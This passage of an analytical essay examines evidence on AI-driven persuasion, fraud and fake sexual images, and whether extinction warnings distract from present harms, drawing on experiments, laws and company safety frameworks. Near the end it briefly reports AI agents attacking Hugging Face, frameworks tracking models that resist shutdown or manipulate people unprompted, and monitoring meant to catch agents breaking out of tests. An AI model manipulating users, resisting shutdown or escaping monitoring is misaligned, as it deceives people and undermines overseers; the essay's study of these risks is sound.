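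Donating part of a £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it's very different from changing a vote. The appeal was also for a genuine charity, so it doesn't show how well the same methods would work for a lie. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in earlier research, the conversations that changed people's opinions were not always the ones that changed their behaviour.

The effects fade considerably. In the 2025 British study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the American election experiment, about a third remained. The 2026 team contacted its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision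 about donating.

Suppose, in line with these results, that the chatbot in the invented example changes the minds of 10% of the persuadable people it talks to, not 2%, and that about 14% of the effect remains when they vote. It would then change 42 votes (3,000 × 0.10 × 0.14), compared with 30 before, because faster forgetting offsets most of the gain from better persuasion.

A propagandist could talk to people the night before an election, so that they vote before the effect fades, or talk to the same people every week. Researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, because the experiments on durability mostly tested one or a few conversations.

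### What happened in the elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in the 2023–2024 election cycle, and many commentators expected AI to cause chaos. Calvet-Bademunt describes one attempt, in which up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) reports another campaign that used AI to try to manipulate Americans who supported Ukraine.

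But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the European elections it studied, including those in Britain and France. Bruce Schneier, who lectures in public policy at Harvard, said in Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* that incidents such as the Biden call were significant but don't seem to have determined the outcome.

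Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think research on political campaigns should have led people to expect roughly this. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 US election cycle. Yet a review of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. Partisanship, social class, friends and family all shape how people vote, so a clever video is only one influence among many.

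Those experiments tested material made by people, mostly one-way messages. They are a good guide to the likely effects of large numbers of AI-written articles, but a weaker guide to the effects of chatbots that reply to people.

The lack of visible damage in 2024 also doesn't prove that AI-generated fake news did no harm. Researchers can't rerun an election without the fake stories to compare the results, and no opinion poll is precise enough to detect a campaign that moved 3,000 votes out of 10 million. The 2024 evidence does largely rule out the prediction of a catastrophe that everyone would see. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) agrees that the catastrophe didn't happen, but warns against mistaking this for stability.

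The next large test is the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an August interview with an election specialist from the Brennan Center, starts from the premise that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create election information. This was much less common in 2024, so the calm of that year is only a rough guide to 2026.

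### What the sceptics may be missing

In a footnote to their 2023 article, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people on social media and then feed them misinformation. They called the idea entirely speculative and set it aside. Hackenburg and colleagues note that by 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Such attempts are therefore no longer speculative, but nobody has published good evidence on whether they work.

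The 1% in the invented example may also be too low for some persuaders. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. A company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to favour one side wouldn't have to persuade anybody to reply. The bias could also be subtle. The psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and learning that the dish is a particular candidate's favourite. This would be a different problem from cheap fake news, and it would come from the system's owner or whoever could influence the system.

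Propagandists may also use AI to run large groups of fake accounts. Older campaigns often had many accounts post the same message word for word. A language model can reword the message for each account, so that hundreds of people seem to have reached the same opinion independently. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses this tactic. Fake accounts can also reply to real people, and *Full Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, predicts that AI will make these accounts more responsive and allow trolling that adapts as it goes.

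Repetition makes claims seem truer in psychological experiments, but Simon and Altay doubt that it works as well in politics. When people heard false statements by Donald Trump repeatedly, Republicans believed them more but Democrats believed them less, and the effect of repetition disappears if people don't trust the source. This argument is reasonable for a famous politician but less convincing for a network of fake accounts posing as neighbours, because those accounts are designed to look like people with no reason to lie. Propagandists still have to get the accounts past the platforms' checks, and better verification would make that harder whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

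The damage to trust is the hardest to measure. A voter who knows that AI can fake a recording may dismiss a genuine one, and a politician can encourage this by calling any embarrassing evidence fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians did this before generative AI existed, and that its success depends more on partisanship than on technology. But Simon and Altay's own evidence gives some reason for concern. In studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. If AI makes them even more suspicious, the main harm may be that they disbelieve accurate reporting. Kasirzadeh's scenario of a society that can't agree on facts in a crisis depends on this kind of damage.

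Exaggerated warnings about fake news could make the problem worse. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that such warnings may reduce trust in accurate news and in the people who report it.

The evidence so far supports Tayyar Madabushi on the cost of producing fake news, but not on the size of its threat to democracy. If production is cheap and even small open models can be persuasive, a rule that stops leading developers' models from writing propaganda won't achieve much by itself. Finding and removing networks of fake accounts disrupts distribution, which is the harder part of the propagandist's job. It makes sense for policies on large chatbots to target the developer, because outsiders can test whether its system favours one party or repeats known propaganda.

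### Fraud and fake sexual images

Fraud can do harm by deceiving far fewer people. Thirty changed votes would make no difference to most elections, but if a chatbot persuaded 30 people to send $10,000 each (again, an invented figure), they would lose $300,000 in total. The deception also has to last only until the money has gone.

Losses from fraud are easier to measure because victims and their banks usually know how much money is missing. AI's share of those losses is harder to determine, because bank statements don't show whether a criminal used AI to write an email or imitate a relative's voice, and without AI the same criminal might have used an older trick. Still, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* judged the evidence that people use AI for fraud to be strong. The evidence that AI affects elections is weaker.

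Fake sexual images made and shared without consent can harm the people they depict, even if only twenty people see them and all of them know they're fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier say that this harm falls disproportionately on women and can be serious even on a small scale. They worry that alarm about AI and democracy will draw attention away from it, and from scams and identity theft. Complaints to the police and to websites undercount the victims, because some never report the images and others don't know they exist.

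A regulator can check fairly quickly whether a policy against either of these harms is working. If banks delay large payments to new accounts, they can see within months whether customers lose less money. If a website has to remove reported images within two days, an inspector can check how many are still there on the third day.

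## Does concern about catastrophe crowd out action on present harms?

Simon, Altay and Mercier worry that alarm about AI and democracy takes attention away from fake sexual images and fraud. Tayyar Madabushi, who is alarmed about AI and democracy, makes much the same complaint about people who warn of human extinction. Anyone who thinks a risk is exaggerated can accuse those who talk about it of distracting others, so the accusation needs its own evidence.

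The crowding-out claim is that present harms would have received more attention, more money or better laws if nobody had warned of catastrophe. Governments may neglect fake news for other reasons, so their neglect isn't enough to prove the claim. The claim could also be true even if spending to counter fake news has grown, because it might have grown faster without the warnings.

### The argument, premise by premise

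Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a professional interest in the answer. They set the argument out like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
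   - AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their bills on AI systems that may exist in future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

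Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT's success may be a simpler explanation for this growth than concern about catastrophe, since it attracted investors and also made people worry about where the technology was going. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent, but note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement too. Tobacco and energy executives had great influence over policy while usually playing down the dangers of their products, so technology executives would probably be influential whatever anyone said about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede, however, that an executive who lobbies for self-regulation can distract from present harms.

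Those who doubt that companies steer the discussion away from present harms point out that Google's chief executive called his company's biased AI images "unacceptable" in 2024. The same year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about agreements that discouraged staff from warning regulators, which looks more like hiding risks than advertising them. They also argue that frightening the public would be a strange way to avoid regulation. These examples are fairly weak evidence. A company has to respond to an embarrassing scandal, whatever it would prefer to talk about.

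Their evidence about politicians is better. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

They also doubt premise 2, because attention to one danger of a technology can make people more interested in its other dangers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adds another reason for doubt by arguing, like Kasirzadeh, that the harms of existing AI systems could add to existential risk. That would give people who fear extinction their own reason to reduce those harms. But some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the training data, while one worried about losing control of a future system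 might consider this a waste.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", which seems fair. But they make it harder to defend than necessary by putting all four effects into one premise. A critic could succeed by showing only that talk about extinction had led politicians to neglect present harms.

The Bletchley summit is probably the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risks were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that the question had also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Swoboda and colleagues answer that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits do on warming rather than air pollution. The British organisers similarly said that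 existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with misinformation and bias. Whether the summit's focus distracted from these harms depends on whether those other bodies then dealt with them.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 American and 1,500 British).

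One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are in the next ten years and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, the same headlines should have made immediate harms seem less serious.

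| Experiment | Rating of immediate risks | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
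| Third | Impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *p* means chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if all of them were false, about three or four would still pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck.

Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to distraction, although only one is clearly different from zero. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which is not quite statistically significant. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. By a rough calculation, its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so they allow for a small distraction effect but not one as large as in the second experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways. Half the people in the second were British, and each person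 rated only one statement of each kind.

In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

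The distraction argument is about limited resources, such as parliamentary time, and the experiments' ratings don't capture those limits. A participant can give every risk ten out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for only six hearings has to choose which risks to cover. Recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in some of the experiments to rank risks and sign a petition, but their published conclusion rests on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading such stories for three years.

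The experiment may also have studied the wrong people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that officials, lobbyists and institutions mostly decide what happens when the public doesn't care much about an issue. If so, the distraction would occur among ministers' advisers and staff at grant-making foundations, and an experiment on ordinary readers would miss it.

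### Headlines and public attention

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their October 2026 essay that the media reward talk of extinction more than better-founded warnings. They say that the summer's attacks by AI agents drew only a few headlines and "orders of magnitude" less attention than Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. The difference in public reaction was probably large, but its size is their impression, since they don't give a count of articles.

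The order of events makes this a poor example of distraction. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the main reports about it came out in August, so a resignation in September can't have taken coverage away from the attacks at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor's simpler explanation is that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. Coxon's warning may even have led some readers to the earlier story. The attacks are also evidence about dangerous capabilities, so if talk of extinction did reduce coverage of them, that was also a loss for people who want governments to prepare for catastrophic hacking.

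Narayanan and Kapoor also say that only about half a percent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll has no separate category for AI, but 1% of respondents named "advancement of computers/technology" in August and September 2026, and less than half a percent did in May, June and July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Because AI gets so little public attention, its dangers compete for that attention far more with issues like the cost of living than with each other.

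Many people say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks, but few bring it up themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues report the same pattern from surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspaper reports of suicides linked to chatbots, a present and unintended harm, prompted people to look up the subject.

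The same team tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that existential risk is "visceral" and finally made the public notice AI safety. Both may be right, because a story can get people to click without getting them to write to their representative, and because the test took place almost a year before Coxon resigned.

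Trippenbach and colleagues, who consider themselves part of the AI safety community, recommend that the community talk to the public about present harms. If campaigners follow this advice, their fear of catastrophe will lead to more publicity for present harms. Critics may still be dissatisfied, because the campaigners' aim is to build support for rules against catastrophe, and rules that achieve that aim may do little for someone who has lost a job to AI.

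### Who gained and lost research money

If talk of extinction had drained money from work on present harms, organisations doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds after the spring of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as evidence that this did not happen. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

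On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's current harms, though they didn't say over how many years.

These figures make a sudden collapse very unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower loss, because foundations often take many months to approve a grant and lists of successful grants don't show unsuccessful applicants. The result also depends on which donor is examined. In 2021, the MacArthur Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over two years, and no renewal was on record by late 2023.

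Misinformation research in the United States did lose funding, and the government's stated reason was free speech. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants, including some for work on misinformation. It said it would not support research against misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. On his first day back in office, President Trump had signed an order against what he called federal censorship. The three agencies that cut their offices for countering foreign influence operations did so under the same administration.

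Concern about extinction isn't needed to explain these cuts, and the administration wasn't moving the money to people who worry about catastrophe. In January 2025 it had revoked Biden's order on AI, which covered both present and catastrophic harms. Trippenbach and colleagues expected American policy to favour faster development over reducing risks of any kind unless the public objected.

Funding for work on catastrophic risk has sometimes paid for research on persuasion. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI, and AISI researchers later took part in the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

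Safety work competes for resources inside a company. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It seems more likely that the company would otherwise have used this computing power to train models or serve customers than to catch fraudsters, so the monitoring is probably crowding out commercial work.

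### What the law does about each risk

Concern about catastrophe does not appear to have taken over lawmaking. If it had, there should be strong laws on catastrophic risk and weak ones on present harms, which is not the actual pattern.

| Risk | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news and political deepfakes | Labelling duties in the AI Act | A federal judge struck down two California laws in 2025 |
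| Fake sexual images | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Take It Down Act (2025), a federal law |
| Catastrophic risks | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | State laws in California and New York |

The EU's AI Act covers both catastrophic risks and present harms. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text have to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work has to disclose that it is one, with some allowance for art and satire. They also have to disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties should help readers of honest publishers, but they will do less about a site like DC Weekly, whose operators invented their journalists and would probably lie about having an editor too.

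Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

The EU has since amended the Act to ban AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, but it also postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, to December 2027 or later. This delays protection against other present harms, such as biased hiring decisions. The EU's stated purpose was to simplify its rules and make them cheaper to follow, and fear of extinction played no obvious part in the amendments.

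In the United States, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has not imposed comparable duties on AI developers to prevent a catastrophe, leaving this to the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

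California also tried to regulate election deepfakes. Of the bills that Newsom signed in September 2024, one would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material, and another restricted who could distribute it. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025. He found that the platform rules conflicted with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and that the distribution limits violated the constitutional right to free speech. Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's signing of deepfake bills as evidence that politicians still attend to present harms. That evidence holds up despite the rulings, since the legislators did act.

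Congress passed a law against fake sexual images almost unanimously, while a court threw out California's laws against fake election videos. Both are present harms, people make them with similar tools, and talk of extinction should distract lawmakers from both about equally, so distraction can't explain the different outcomes. Most of the difference comes from free speech law, because American courts protect false statements about politicians much more strongly than they protect sexual images of someone who never agreed to them. Politics probably matters as well, since members of both parties can support a teenager whose classmates have faked her picture, but they seldom agree on which election stories are false.

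Laws on catastrophic risk have also met resistance, mainly because of cost. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he said it could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation, and that it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies more on publication and reporting. If fear of catastrophe had dominated his thinking, he would presumably have signed the stronger bill.

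TechTarget describes another pattern, in which governments act quickly on security threats and slowly on fairness, job losses and the concentration of power. Its example is a White House executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, issued after reports about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the people it quotes sell AI or security products, but its explanation is plausible. Some agency already has the job of handling a cyberattack, whereas nobody is clearly in charge when a thousand employers use the same biased software.

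This version of the complaint should worry Gebru more than Tayyar Madabushi, because TechTarget counts disinformation among the security threats that get early attention. The complaint also doesn't depend on talk of extinction, because the order followed evidence of an ability a model already had.

### How companies decide which risks to track

Company rules offer better evidence than laws do that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework rated four kinds of risk on a scale from low to critical: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion.

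In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says a tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

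The decision follows from the criteria. Fake news rarely kills thousands of people, at least directly, and in experiments the effects of AI persuasion mostly wore off within months, so they are hard to call irremediable. But OpenAI chose the criteria, which give more weight to sudden disasters. A company that stops tracking a present harm because it has decided to concentrate on catastrophe is doing roughly what the critics complain of.

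It is less clear how much the change mattered. OpenAI continued to publish reports on propagandists who used its products. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. But OpenAI dropped its public commitment to track the risk. When a company tracks a risk, outsiders can compare its behaviour with thresholds it announced in advance, which they can't do when it decides case by case.

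OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under California's law and the EU's code, covers four kinds of risk. One is "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. Lawmakers' concern with large-scale risk therefore led OpenAI to address fake news again, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

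Manipulation has returned to the framework, but in less detail than hacking, weapons and loss of control. Each of those has three numbered levels of danger, with examples, while manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring how people use a model may work better than testing it before release. That is reasonable for influence operations, since a propagandist's request for an article can look like anyone else's until hundreds of accounts post the results. But monitoring doesn't help with propagandists who use open models.

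Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, calls risks like persuasion "orphans". He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identified four filters that affect which risks a company keeps on its own list. A risk is more likely to stay if the company can measure it, if it is severe enough, if someone can audit the work, and if managing it doesn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Between OpenAI's two documents, regulators had begun to influence the list, but he finds little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more likely.

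Maynard's account fits the OpenAI case well. Three of the filters would work against persuasion even if nobody had mentioned extinction, and only severity has much to do with concern about catastrophe. The paper is a preprint, and he developed it from a draft he produced with an Anthropic model, which is slightly awkward because the study compares Anthropic with its rivals. Documents also can't show which filter mattered most in a private meeting.

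In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a level of ability that calls for extra precautions. The company is concerned about models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The same update also covered models that might resist being switched off. Within five months, one company removed persuasion from its framework for severe risks and another added it to its own, which suggests that concern about catastrophe doesn't determine whether such frameworks include persuasion.

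Google DeepMind may have had a legal reason, since the EU's code of practice, which covers manipulation, had come out in July 2025, two months before the update. The category was still in version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, according to an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But in March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) also called its manipulation level "exploratory", so neither company claims to know yet when a model is too persuasive to release.

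OpenAI may change its list again. Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after the attack on Hugging Face and because GPT-6 Astra was close to the critical level for hacking. No law requires OpenAI to keep the list, so its decision on whether to restore persuasion will be a better test of its priorities than the document it wrote for regulators.

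### Rules that could cover both

Google DeepMind's method for testing manipulation is useful for studying both misuse and misalignment. It measures people's attitudes, assigns them at random to one of three groups, and then measures their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The first group gets material that doesn't involve AI, the second talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model without those instructions. Results from the second group show how much help a propagandist could get. Results from the third can show whether a model manipulates people when nobody has told it to, which is a worry about misalignment.

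Incident reporting could do the same, but the thresholds would have to change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, but it still leaves out harm spread across many small incidents. If criminals used a chatbot to take $10,000 each from 200,000 people, the victims would lose $2 billion in 200,000 separate incidents. A regulator could fix this by asking companies to report quarterly totals for fraud and influence operations, to the same office and on the same forms as sudden emergencies.

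Outside audits need even less adjustment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations that study AI systems (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI says it relies on monitoring to catch influence operations. An assessor who checks whether the monitoring detects an agent breaking out of a test could also check how many fake news campaigns it misses, if the assessor's instructions cover that question and someone on the team knows what such a campaign looks like.
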